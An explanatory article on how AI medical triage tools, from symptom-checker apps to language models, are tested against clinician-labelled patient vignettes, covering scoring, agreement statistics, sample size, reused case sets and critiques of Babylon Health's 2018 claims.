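# Testing AI medical triage systems against cases labelled by clinicians

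## What a labelled triage case is and how answers are scored

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments, telephone advice lines and doctors' surgeries do it because more people ask for help than staff can see at once. For a long time only nurses and doctors did this work. Symptom checkers (websites and apps where people without medical training enter their symptoms) and chatbots that run on large language models (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) now give the same kind of advice. An AI triage system takes a patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history and returns a triage level, for example "go to an emergency department", "see a clinician" or "look after yourself at home".

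Developers and researchers usually test an AI triage system on written cases before patients rely on it. Each case pairs a short description of a patient, known as a vignette, with the level of care that counts as correct, known as the reference label. Many papers call this label the "ground truth" or "gold standard". A tester enters each vignette and compares the system's answer with the label. The result depends heavily on who chose the labels and which errors the score counts.

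### Who sorts patients, and into which levels

A triage nurse in an emergency department assesses the patient in person. American departments commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale created by the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, the nurse first judges how stable the patient is and how likely they are to get worse. For stable patients, the nurse then predicts how many of the department's resources they will need.

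Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation*, point out that nurses on the telephone lack visual cues and clinical tests, which raises the risk of judging a caller less ill than they are. Telephone scales tend to state a time limit. For example, the Tokyo house-call service studied in *Factors associated with undertriage in patients classified by the need to visit a hospital by telephone triage* sorts callers into five colours: red for an ambulance now, orange for a hospital visit within one hour, yellow within six, green within 24, and white for no visit.

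Studies of symptom checkers mostly use three triage levels: emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, recommend this scale so that readers can compare studies. Some answers, such as "see a doctor today", don't clearly fit one level. Kopka and Feufel would count that answer as non-emergency, then repeat the analysis counting it as an emergency to see whether the results hold.

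A recommendation is under-triage if it is less urgent than the reference label, and over-triage if it is more urgent. Under-triage can harm the patient, whose condition may worsen while they wait. Over-triage uses up scarce staff and beds, and *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* notes that it can also harm the patient directly through unnecessary tests and treatments.

Reducing under-triage tends to increase over-triage, and vice versa. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, assessors rated calls handled by nurses and general practitioners on a seven-step scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage. Clinically relevant under-triage occurred in 3.7% of the nurses' calls and 7.3% of the general practitioners', but the nurses were about twice as likely to over-triage to a clinically relevant degree. Which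 group did better depends on both these rates and how many unnecessary visits one would accept to avoid a missed emergency.

### One case, field by field

In a joint project of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization, seven doctors wrote 24 fictional cases of abdominal pain. ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment (TG-Symptom)* (2023) prints one in full. Apart from administrative entries it contains the following, in slightly plainer words than the original:

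| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Biological sex and age | Female, 21 |
| Presenting complaint | Sharp pain in the lower right abdomen for about 12 hours, steadily worse |
| Additional evidence: present | One episode of vomiting, nausea, feverish since last night, temperature 38.2 °C, dry mouth, feels generally unwell, smoker |
| Additional evidence: absent or normal | No blood in the vomit, no diarrhoea or constipation, no pain on passing urine, no vaginal bleeding; drinking and passing urine normally; last period two weeks ago; denies recent unprotected sex; no other medical history |
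| Typicality | Typical |
| True condition | Appendicitis |
| Triage level | EC (emergency care) |

The system under test receives the patient's sex and age, the complaint and the evidence. The tester withholds the condition and the triage level.

The negative findings matter as much as the positive ones. The doctors' list of possible conditions included urinary infection and ectopic pregnancy, which painless urination, a recent period and the absence of bleeding make less likely. Few patients would volunteer that much information. Kopka and Feufel criticise vignettes because clinicians mostly write them after the fact, with information that someone at home with a stomach ache may not have.

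The case may also omit details that a symptom checker might ask about, such as whether the pain began near the navel or whether it hurts to walk. Clinicians entering the case tend to fill such gaps from experience, while laypeople guess or skip the question, so the same vignette can produce different advice. Kopka and Feufel propose having at least two people (inputters) enter the case, telling them to choose "not sure" whenever the vignette doesn't contain the answer, and using the advice that most of them received.

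A "typical" patient looks the way a textbook would lead a doctor to expect. Evaluations are rarely designed to include atypical patients, partly because such patients are hard to label reliably. In an earlier ITU example, a 25-year-old man is vomiting, with crampy central abdominal pain, diarrhoea and no fever. The case lists viral gastroenteritis as the expected condition and self-care as the expected triage level, but the correct condition is appendicitis. Self-care is a reasonable label based on his symptoms, but appendicitis calls for emergency care, the level the group assigned to it elsewhere. Whether a system is scored as correct for sending him to hospital therefore depends on whether the label reflects his symptoms or his actual condition.

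### Five sources of a reference label

- The author of the case can supply the label, as the ITU doctors did. This is quick, but it rests on one person's judgement. The same project labelled a two-year-old girl with a kidney infection "primary care", although its own table of conditions had put acute kidney infection at emergency care.
- A panel of clinicians can read the case and vote or discuss it. Patwardhan's test of an assistant from the health technology company Verily, *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026), assigned five physicians to each case, took the most common answer, and generally resolved ties towards the more urgent level.
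- A protocol or guideline can fix the label in advance. Patwardhan's team built its 800 cases from a published handbook for telephone nurses, which put 100 of them at self-care. After the removal of 28 cases, at least 72 of those 100 remained. The physicians placed only 59 cases in that category, so they must have moved at least 13 to another one.
- The decision recorded in practice can serve as the label, for instance the level that a triage nurse entered when the patient arrived. It comes from a real encounter and costs little to collect, but it carries over any mistake the nurse made.
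- What later happened to the patient can show whether the advice was right. ITU's doctors discussed running systems on the symptoms of real patients and comparing the output with the diagnosis and level of care at the end of the episode.

The most common way to address the weakness of a single judge is to use a panel, but doctors on a panel often disagree. ITU cites a study in which six experienced physicians agreed unanimously on the correct triage for only 35% of vignettes. Each physician matched the consensus of all six on between 69% and 92% of cases, and this range overstates their agreement because each physician's own opinion counted towards the consensus. A system that scores 80% against such labels may be about as good as the people who wrote them. Having the panel discuss each case until everyone agrees gives a cleaner label, but ITU observes that it hides how uncertain the panel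 was.

Outcomes can mislead as labels, even though they look more objective than opinions. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* compared the urgency that staff assigned to 98,946 patients with the care those patients went on to receive. It flagged 1,725 of them (1.7%) as potentially under-triaged, most because a hospital admitted them within 24 hours. But hospitals discharged 63% of those admitted patients within a day, and some had only come in for a planned procedure. Nor does the lack of an emergency visit prove that a tool rated a case too urgently. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that in one study 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies made no emergency visit in the next 48 hours. The outcome alone does not show whether the tool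 was too cautious or the patients ignored it.

### From answers to scores

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many cases with each reference label received each answer from the system. The example below uses an invented set of 100 cases. Each row is a reference label, and each column is an answer.

| Reference label | Answer: emergency | Answer: see a clinician | Answer: self-care | Total |
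|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| See a clinician | 8 | 36 | 6 | 50 |
| Self-care | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 48 | 27 | 100 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Cells to the right of the diagonal are under-triage (3 + 1 + 6 = 10 cases), and cells to the left are over-triage (8 + 1 + 9 = 18 cases). The next table gives the usual scores for this system and for one that answers "emergency" to every case.

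| Score | Formula | Invented system | Always "emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all cases | 72/100 = 72% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Under-triage, overall | answers below the label ÷ all cases | 10/100 = 10% | 0/100 = 0% |
| Under-triage of emergencies | emergencies given a lower level ÷ all emergencies | 4/20 = 20% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Over-triage | answers above the label ÷ all non-emergencies | 18/80 = 22.5% | 80/80 = 100% |
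| Safety rate | answers at or above the label ÷ all cases | 90/100 = 90% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Inclination to over-triage | over-triage errors ÷ all errors | 18/28 = 64% | 80/80 = 100% |

The second system has a perfect safety rate but is useless, because it would send every patient with a sore throat to hospital. A safety rate therefore means little without an over-triage rate.

Denominators cause more confusion than the formulas do. The invented system's under-triage rate is 10% of all cases but 20% of emergencies, and a paper could report either figure as "the under-triage rate". Patwardhan calculates urgent under-triage as a share of urgent cases, non-urgent under-triage as a share of non-urgent cases, and over-triage as a share of all cases that were not urgent. Other studies narrow the numerator. The systematic review of AI triage tools found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and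 suggests that the lowest came from a study with a stricter definition, limited to harm.

The case mix, meaning the shares of urgent, less urgent and minor cases, also changes the score. Suppose the invented system moves to a service where 2 users in 100 have an emergency, 38 need a clinician and 60 can stay at home, and its error rates at each level stay the same. Its safety rate rises from 90% to 95% because more of the cases are self-care cases, which no system can under-triage, but it still misses one emergency in five. ITU suggests weighting each case by how common its condition is. This brings the overall score closer to what a real service would see, but gives rare, dangerous conditions very little influence on it.

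Reporting accuracy separately for each level avoids much of this trouble. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *symptomcheckR*, a software package that computes these scores, give the example of the symptom checker Ask NHS. Its accuracy was 61% overall, but 80% on self-care cases, 73% on non-emergencies and only 33% on emergencies. The example also shows the need for a score they call comprehensiveness, the share of cases for which a system gives any recommendation. The set had 45 cases, but the accuracy figure works out as 20 correct answers out of 33, which leaves out the other 12 cases.

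### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement between a system and its labels is luck. Cohen's kappa, the best known agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the answers were unrelated to the labels. To calculate pₑ, each level's share of the labels is multiplied by its share of the answers, and the products are added. In the invented set that is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.371, so κ = (0.72 − 0.371) ÷ 0.629 ≈ 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the system that always answers "emergency".

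Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, although advising self-care in an emergency is a worse miss than advising a clinic visit. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the levels:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

If an error of one level has a penalty of 1 and an error of two levels has a penalty of 2, the invented system's average penalty is 0.30, compared with 0.758 expected by chance, so its weighted kappa is about 0.60. Some researchers square the distance instead, which gives 0.67 for the same table, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the weights. The usual weights also penalise a rating that is too urgent as much as one that is not urgent enough, so a system can have a high weighted kappa and still miss a worrying number of emergencies.

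Researchers use the same coefficients to measure how much two doctors agree on the labels. Kappa can be low even if the two doctors almost always agree when nearly all cases belong to one level, because pₑ is then very high. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement, pₑ, differently. It averages the two raters' shares for each level to get π, adds up π × (1 − π) over the levels, and divides by the number of levels minus one. For the invented set, AC1 is 0.59.

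### How much a small set can prove

The invented system under-triaged 4 of 20 emergencies. Another 20 emergencies might have produced two errors or seven. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, so it suits small counts. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true error rate at which four or more errors in 20 would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer errors would have that probability. For 4 out of 20, the interval runs from 5.7% to 43.7%. With 40 errors in 200 emergencies, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to roughly 15% to 26%.

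To account for this uncertainty, Patwardhan requires the upper end of the interval to fall below the limit, which was 5% for under-triage of urgent cases. A set with 20 emergencies could not pass this test, because the upper end would be about 17% even with no errors.

There is a shortcut for a clean result. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. This is the rule of three: no errors in n cases still leaves room, at 95% confidence, for a true rate of up to about 3/n. (It is a one-sided limit, so it comes out a little lower than the top of the two-sided interval above.)

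When calculating the upper limit on an error rate, n must be the number of cases in which the error could have happened. The best known set of vignettes, from 2015, includes 15 emergencies among its 45 cases. A system that got all 15 right could still miss up to about one emergency in five. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 300 emergencies with no misses, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 3,000.

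The cases must also be independent. Repeating a vignette, or changing only the patient's name, does not add a case. Patwardhan's team found 26 duplicates among its generated cases and removed them. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled, not for wrong labels or for vignettes that differ from the people who will use the system.

### Analytical and clinical validation

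Regulators have separate names for testing software on known cases and testing whether it helps patients. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary international group of regulators, defined them in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). Analytical validation tests whether the software correctly turns its input into accurate, reliable and precise output. Clinical validation tests whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in clinical care. IMDRF requires both for any medical software, along with evidence that the output has an accepted link to the condition.

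The analytical question is whether the system returns "emergency" when someone types in the vignette of the 21-year-old with appendicitis. Vignettes can answer that, but they show almost nothing about the clinical question of what happens when a real woman in pain uses the system. She may leave out the fever, misread the advice or decide to wait until morning. Patwardhan therefore calls the Verily test an analytical validation, and says that a study with actual users should come before broader clinical use. Many papers use the term "clinical validation" more loosely, for tests on vignettes alone.

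The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Manufacturers may support clinical validation with existing studies, even studies of a different use if they can justify the extrapolation. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) repeats the 2017 definition of clinical validation and stresses that clinical evaluation covers the whole device, including its user and the workflow around it. But it lists both simulations and prospective studies as possible designs, with the choice depending on the intended use and the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its own guidance on the clinical evaluation of such software on 7 January 2026, according to *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a review of the changes by the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

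## The 45 cases of 2015 and their reuse for a decade

The best known vignettes come from the first systematic study of symptom checkers' accuracy. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) compiled 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical resources. Fifteen describe emergencies, such as a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), 15 describe problems that can wait for an appointment, such as a middle-ear infection, and 15 describe problems that people can treat themselves, such as a cold. The study classed advice to call an ambulance, go to an emergency department or see a doctor immediately as emergency care. It classed advice to stay at home or go to a pharmacy as self-care, and everything in between as non-emergency care.

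According to Kopka and Feufel, two physicians rated each case separately and then discussed their disagreements, and a researcher who had no part in the labelling entered all the cases. But the labels seem to be poorly documented. The systematic review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) lists the 2015 study as not reporting how it set the triage levels.

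Of the 23 symptom checkers, 15 gave triage advice. Their advice was right in 57% of 532 evaluations, each of which was one symptom checker's answer to one case. It was right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergencies and 33% of self-care cases, and individual products scored between 33% and 78%. The self-care result was poor partly because of how some products were designed. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues, 2021) points out that four of the 15 never recommended self-care, and that one of these, iTriage, recommended emergency care every time. That policy scores 33% because emergencies make up a third of the cases.

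### The same cases five years later

In 2020, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues ran the 45 cases again on 22 apps (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, 2022). Median accuracy was 56%, compared with 59% in 2015. The table covers only the apps that could recommend all three levels. Its first and last rows are calculated from the study's confusion matrices.

| | 2015 (11 apps) | 2020 (17 apps) |
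|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 61% | 59% |
| Emergencies recognised | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergencies recognised | 58% | 72% |
| Self-care cases recognised | 46% | 46% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Safety rate | 90% | 80% |

Accuracy barely changed between 2015 and 2020, but the apps became much less cautious. They made 2.8 over-triage errors for each under-triage error in 2015 and only 1.1 in 2020.

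Some of this may reflect which apps were on the market, since only eight of the original 15 were still available, and five of those eight had improved in overall accuracy. A single research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, entered all the cases. The researchers also changed one scoring rule. When an app gave separate advice for each possible diagnosis, they used the advice for the first diagnosis, whereas Semigran's team had used the most urgent advice. But this change affected only one app in the table, so it altered too few answers to explain a fall of 22 percentage points in the recognition of emergencies.

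The follow-up also shows why a test of diagnosis can't replace a test of triage. When an app listed the correct diagnosis first, its triage advice was still wrong 38% of the time.

In their 2021 study, Schmieding and colleagues gave the cases, reworded in plain English, to 91 American adults without medical training. On average, these laypeople triaged 61% of the cases correctly, compared with 58% for the 15 apps from 2015. The apps recognised more emergencies (81% against 68%), but they sent a quarter of the self-care cases to emergency care, while the laypeople sent only 4%. By 2020 the apps' errors looked much like those of laypeople, so it is doubtful that a typical user would gain much from using one.

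### Why researchers kept using the set

Half of the other 18 studies in the 2025 review took their cases from the 2015 set, either directly or through a later set built on it. There were good reasons to reuse the cases, which were free, covered all three levels and came with labels. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, count direct comparison with the original study as a strength of reusing its cases, but also as a possible source of bias. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* gives the set's use in earlier studies as one reason for choosing it. A set of 45 cases was also not unusually small, since the ten studies that Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* had between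 27 and 214 patients or vignettes.

One vignette that shows these faults describes a 30-year-old man whose right eye has been painful and swollen for a day. It reports where a clinician found tenderness and redness on the lower eyelid, and adds that the rest of the physical examination, including the eyeball, was normal. Most of the 45 vignettes include details that a patient at home could not supply. *Importance of Patient History*, which required cases with examination findings or test results, excluded only 12 for having neither.

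Textbook cases also tend to be clear-cut, because they are written to teach a condition. Some describe problems that few people would look up, such as Kopka and Feufel's example of recurrent mouth ulcers, which people who have had them before easily recognise.

The equal thirds make it easy to compare levels but don't reflect real demand. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7% of 3.2 million assessments in one year on Germany's medical on-call service were classified as emergencies. Other services will have different shares, since people who think they are dying call an ambulance instead of the on-call service, but a third would be remarkably high for a tool that the general public uses at home.

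Finally, the cases and their answers are public. In the 2022 follow-up, Schmieding and colleagues warned that developers might have tuned their apps on them. Their concern was about diagnosis, where the median share of cases with the correct condition listed first had risen from 36% to 46%. The risk is greater for language models, because they learn from huge collections of web text that may include the cases, and some can look them up during the test. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated score partly measures recall, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new patient.

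### Cases in patients' own words

The most direct fix is to collect cases from people who are deciding whether to seek care. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) did this in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, using posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that experimenters should sample their test material from the situations they want to draw conclusions about. This preserves natural connections between facts. For example, chest pain and breathlessness point to a heart attack in an 85-year-old but more often to a panic attack in a 20-year-old.

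The team downloaded 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023. After removing duplicates and posts of more than 1,000 characters, it drew from the rest at random. It rejected posts that needed a photograph, included laboratory values or described something a professional had already seen. Quotas kept the mix of complaints close to what people enter into symptom checkers, for example five cases of muscle or bone pain and one of chest pain. The team went through 526 posts to fill the 45 places. It corrected typing errors and added metric units but otherwise left the wording unchanged. Two physicians agreed on the labels.

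They then tested 198 laypeople, 12 apps and five language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The table compares accuracy on the old and new cases. The last row is each group's old accuracy, recalculated for the new set's case mix from its accuracy at each urgency level. The published percentages imply that the new set had 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases.

| Accuracy, old → new cases | Laypeople | Apps | Language models |
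|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 61% → 62% | 49% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| Emergencies | 68% → 79% | 54% → 75% | 67% → 50% |
| Non-emergencies | 68% → 73% | 61% → 76% | 88% → 95% |
| Self-care | 47% → 35% | 32% → 47% | 19% → 6% |
| Old accuracy at the new case mix | 62% | 52% | 67% |

The language models' ten-point gain comes almost entirely from the change in case mix. They did well on non-emergencies, and the new set has twice as many. The apps still show a large gain after the recalculation, but part of it may come from the scoring. Two students entered each new case, and the researchers counted it as solved if either got it right, while the older results used one person's entries. The older results were also from 2020, and the apps may have changed since.

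The choice of cases also changed which app looked best. On a score that adjusts for case difficulty, Drugs.com fell from first place on the old cases to joint seventh on the new ones, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first.

These results are some evidence against contamination, at least in the models of 2023. A model that had memorised the 2015 answers should have scored far above 58% and should not have missed four in five of the self-care cases. Later models have had more chances to learn the answers, and RepVig's own cases are now public too. Kopka and colleagues therefore recommend sampling new cases continually and keeping their solutions unpublished.

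The new set contains only two emergencies, which is a serious weakness in a safety test. A system that recognised both could still miss as many as 78% of emergencies in general, at 95% confidence. The language models' safety rate rose from 87% to 96% on the new cases even though they recognised a smaller share of the emergencies. Representative sampling gives a better estimate of average performance, but it includes few dangerous cases because they are rare in real life.

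Weighting the cases is one way to avoid this problem. Seidel and colleagues took a random sample of 50,000 assessments from the German on-call data and used software to group those with similar answers. They turned each of 514 groups into one typical case, which a language model wrote up as a vignette. Each case's weight is the number of assessments in its group. A tester can estimate the error rate for the whole service by adding up the weights of the cases the system got wrong and dividing by the total weight.

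A set can therefore include extra emergencies without distorting the overall estimate. The team dropped groups of fewer than 30 assessments but kept 16 small ones that consisted entirely of emergencies. Of the 514 cases, 49 were labelled as emergencies. A system that missed none of these could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%, a much tighter limit than 78%. However, the urgency levels so far come from the service's triage software, and medical experts have not yet reviewed the vignettes.

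### Dropping cases that do not track overall performance

Another way to repair the vignettes is to treat them like exam questions. Test theory, the branch of statistics for exams and questionnaires, supplies two measures. Item difficulty is the share of test-takers who solve a case, so despite the name, a high value means an easy case. Item-total correlation measures whether the test-takers who solve a case also do well on the other cases of the same level.

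Suppose five apps are tested on a case, and they solve 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3 of the other cases. If only the best three solve this case, its item-total correlation is about 0.9. If only the worst two solve it, the correlation is about −0.9, and including the case would narrow the gap between good and bad apps.

*How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2023) applied these measures to two well-known studies and found many cases with very low or negative correlations. It also found that apps tended to answer the easier cases and skip harder ones, so plain accuracy often overstated the apps' ability.

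Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, then used the measures to shorten the RepVig set. They removed cases that nobody had solved and cases with a negative correlation, which eliminated six for the apps. They then cut every group of complaints to about 60% of its size, keeping the cases with the highest correlations, which left 27. The apps' accuracy on the short set correlated almost perfectly (0.995) with their accuracy on the full one, but this partly reflects overlap, since every case in the short set is also in the full set. The apps' short set also kept only one of the two emergencies.

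The cases that every system gets wrong may be the ones that matter most, so removing them could distort a result. All five language models got the same nine of the 45 cases wrong. Removing those nine would have raised the models' average accuracy from 68% to 84% and helped to hide their main weakness, which is that they hardly ever recommend self-care. Kopka and Feufel kept the full set for language models because too few cases had a usable correlation.

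In their later guidance, they partly accept the objection. Testers may keep a case that no system has solved if it is clinically plausible and physicians can solve it. The guidance makes no such exception for negative correlations, although these can also come from real and dangerous cases. For example, if a woman's heart attack causes only nausea, apps that handle typical cases well might all suggest a stomach upset, while a crude app that sends everyone with nausea to hospital gets it right. The correlation would be negative, but the case belongs in any safety test. With only a dozen apps, a correlation can also be negative by chance. A negative value is a good reason to have clinicians check the case's wording and label, but deleting the case automatically seems hard to justify unless the only aim is to rank products.

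### SCARF's seven steps

Kopka and Feufel combined these repairs in the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), the 2026 guidance from which the scoring recommendations in the previous section come. It has seven steps:

1. Define the decision and the population of interest, sample suitable cases and label them, preferably with two panels of physicians.
2. Try the cases on a few systems and remove those that fail the statistical checks.
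3. Have at least two people enter every case under a fixed protocol.
4. Convert the advice to three levels and report agreement between the inputters along with the standard scores.
5. Interpret the results for the intended use, then either improve the system and repeat the test or move on.
6. Give the system to users and measure whether their decisions improve.
7. Run a clinical trial with real patients and their own symptoms.

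In this scheme, developers can use vignettes only as far as step 5, to identify the systems that are worth the expense of the last two steps.

Two details of SCARF look weak if the aim is to show that a system is safe. First, it recommends at least 45 cases, the number used in 2015, because one evaluator can prepare and enter that many in a reasonable time. This minimum isn't based on how rare an error the test could detect. In a conference talk, *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, Kopka (2026) still lists the right number of cases as an open question. Second, step 5 lets developers who have improved their system return to step 3 with the same cases. After a few rounds, the system may perform better on those cases than on patients, which is a small-scale form of contamination. Using new cases for the final test would avoid this.

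### Apps, language models and laypeople compared

Most of the published evidence predates these repairs. In the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues, 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often in how they chose their cases. The review's average accuracies, with the range across studies in brackets, were:

| Triage level | Apps | Language models | Laypeople |
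|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75% (57–100%) | 67% (50–87%) | 68% (58–79%) |
| Non-emergency | 70% (55–83%) | 94% (87–100%) | 71% (68–73%) |
| Self-care | 42% (0–74%) | 11% (6–17%) | 36% (25–47%) |

Earlier reviews, including the one by Wallace and colleagues and *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019), had no figures for unaided laypeople. Comparing apps with laypeople matters because even a mediocre app could help people who judge worse on their own. On these figures, laypeople need the most help in deciding whether they can safely stay at home. The language models gave almost no help with this because they sent nearly everyone to a clinician. The models tested were GPT-4 and others from its time or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

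Overall accuracy ranged from 58% to 76% for language models, but from 11.5% to 90% for individual apps. The models' range may be narrower partly because three of the studies that tested them used the 2015 cases or adaptations of them. Differences between products account for only part of the apps' wider range, since a single app, Symptomate, scored 11.5% in one study and 78% in another.

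## Babylon's 2018 comparison of its system with doctors

In June 2018, Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, compared its triage system with doctors. The company already ran GP at Hand, an online general practice within the UK's National Health Service (NHS), and its chatbot advised users where to seek care. Babylon offered the chatbot as a first step before seeing a doctor, so doctors were a relevant comparison as well as laypeople. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) reported in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* that a new version of the system gave safer triage advice, on average, than human doctors.

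The system is a Bayesian network, a model that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities, many of them estimated by medical experts. It uses the patient's answers to estimate the probability of each disease. For each of six triage levels, from calling an ambulance to self-care, it multiplies each disease's probability by the harm that would follow if the patient had the disease and took that advice. It adds up these products, plus a penalty for urgent advice, and recommends the level with the lowest total. Fixed rules override the calculation when certain red-flag symptoms occur together. The developer sets the penalty and can lower it to raise the safety rate, but this increases over-triage.

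### The role-play test

Two American doctors from outside the company, Megan Mahoney of Stanford and Benjamin White of Massachusetts General Hospital, helped create 100 vignettes. Each described a patient aged 16 or over with a condition the system was built to recognise. The vignettes therefore excluded skin conditions, pregnancy-related conditions and childhood illness.

General practitioners (GPs) played the patients. Some worked for Babylon, though none had helped to develop the model. The vignettes listed what they should volunteer and what they should reveal only if asked. In one, a 35-year-old man complains of sneezing and a stuffy nose. If the doctor asks an open question, he mentions that this happens every spring, but he doesn't say that he has no fever unless asked directly. The test therefore measured how well the doctors and the chatbot gathered information, which a test can't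 do if it gives them the whole vignette.

Seven locum (temporary) GPs acted as the doctors. Each "patient" consulted several of them and the chatbot separately, then moved on to a new vignette. The chatbot handled all 100 cases, and each doctor handled between 47 and 78.

White then read each vignette and rated the lists of possible diagnoses in random order, without knowing which came from the system. The doctors had to pick their diagnoses from the system's list of conditions so that the source stayed hidden. For triage, White set the least urgent and most urgent acceptable levels for each vignette. Razzaki and colleagues called an answer "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the lower limit, and "appropriate" if it fell within the range.

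A range allows for reasonable disagreement between doctors, but the result depends on how wide the judge makes it. Three GPs employed by Babylon set their own ranges for the same answers. The last column below shows the share of answers above the upper limit, calculated as the difference between the two published scores. The doctors' figures are averages over the seven doctors.

| Who set the range | Safe: system / doctors | Appropriate: system / doctors | Too cautious: system / doctors |
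|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97.0% / 93.1% | 90.0% / 90.5% | 7.0% / 2.6% |
| Babylon GP 1 | 90.0% / 89.2% | 74.0% / 83.5% | 16.0% / 5.7% |
| Babylon GP 2 | 81.0% / 75.3% | 75.0% / 71.5% | 6.0% / 3.8% |
| Babylon GP 3 | 90.0% / 87.1% | 81.0% / 83.6% | 9.0% / 3.5% |

The company publicised the first row. The share of the system's answers judged unsafe varied from 3% to 19% depending on who set the range, a much bigger difference than any between the system and the doctors. By all four people's standards, the system was safer than the average doctor, which counts in Babylon's favour, but it was also too cautious more often. The simplest explanation is that it leaned further towards urgent care than the doctors did, not that it was better at telling urgent cases from minor ones.

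### The exam score and the launch

Babylon announced the results at a live-streamed event at the Royal College of Physicians in London. Much of the publicity was about a separate test, which used questions like those in the exam that trainee GPs must pass. Babylon said its system had scored 81%, compared with an average pass mark of 72% over five years.

This test measured diagnosis, not triage. The system received 15 sample questions from the written exam with all the information, and 36 practice cases for the consultation exam, where it got details only if it asked for them. It earned credit if the right condition was among its top three suggestions, which happened in 13 of the 15 questions and 27 of the 36 cases. The 81% figure doesn't appear in the paper and is probably the simple average of the two percentages, 86.7% and 75.0%, since pooling the cases gives 78%. The 72% pass mark applied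 to the whole exam, which also tests skills such as managing a patient's treatment.

In *Babylon’s ‘chatbot’ claims were no more than clever PR*, Finnikin, a GP and researcher, objected that Babylon's paper looked like a journal article but had no peer review and no conflict-of-interest statement. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, also rejected the comparison, according to ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'*. In a statement printed below Finnikin's article, Babylon described its advice as "on-par with top-rated practising clinicians".

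### The *Lancet* letter and Babylon's reply

In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to the *Lancet*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) praised Babylon for publishing its methods but found no convincing evidence that its system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and said it "might perform significantly worse". Coiera (2018) had already set out many of the objections in detail in *Paper Review*. Digital Health printed the full reply from Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, in *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018).

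The critics thought the test was too small to show how the system would do on a larger, randomly chosen set of cases, and Coiera noted that nobody had tested whether the differences could be due to chance. Johri replied that the test was a pilot for an initial comparison, and that it used twice as many vignettes as Semigran and colleagues had in 2015. Johri conceded the point by calling the test a pilot. Using more vignettes than the earlier study doesn't do much to answer the criticism, because the number needed depends on the size of the difference claimed. With three unsafe answers in 100, the exact 95% interval for the safety rate is 91.5% to 99.4%, which includes the doctors' average.

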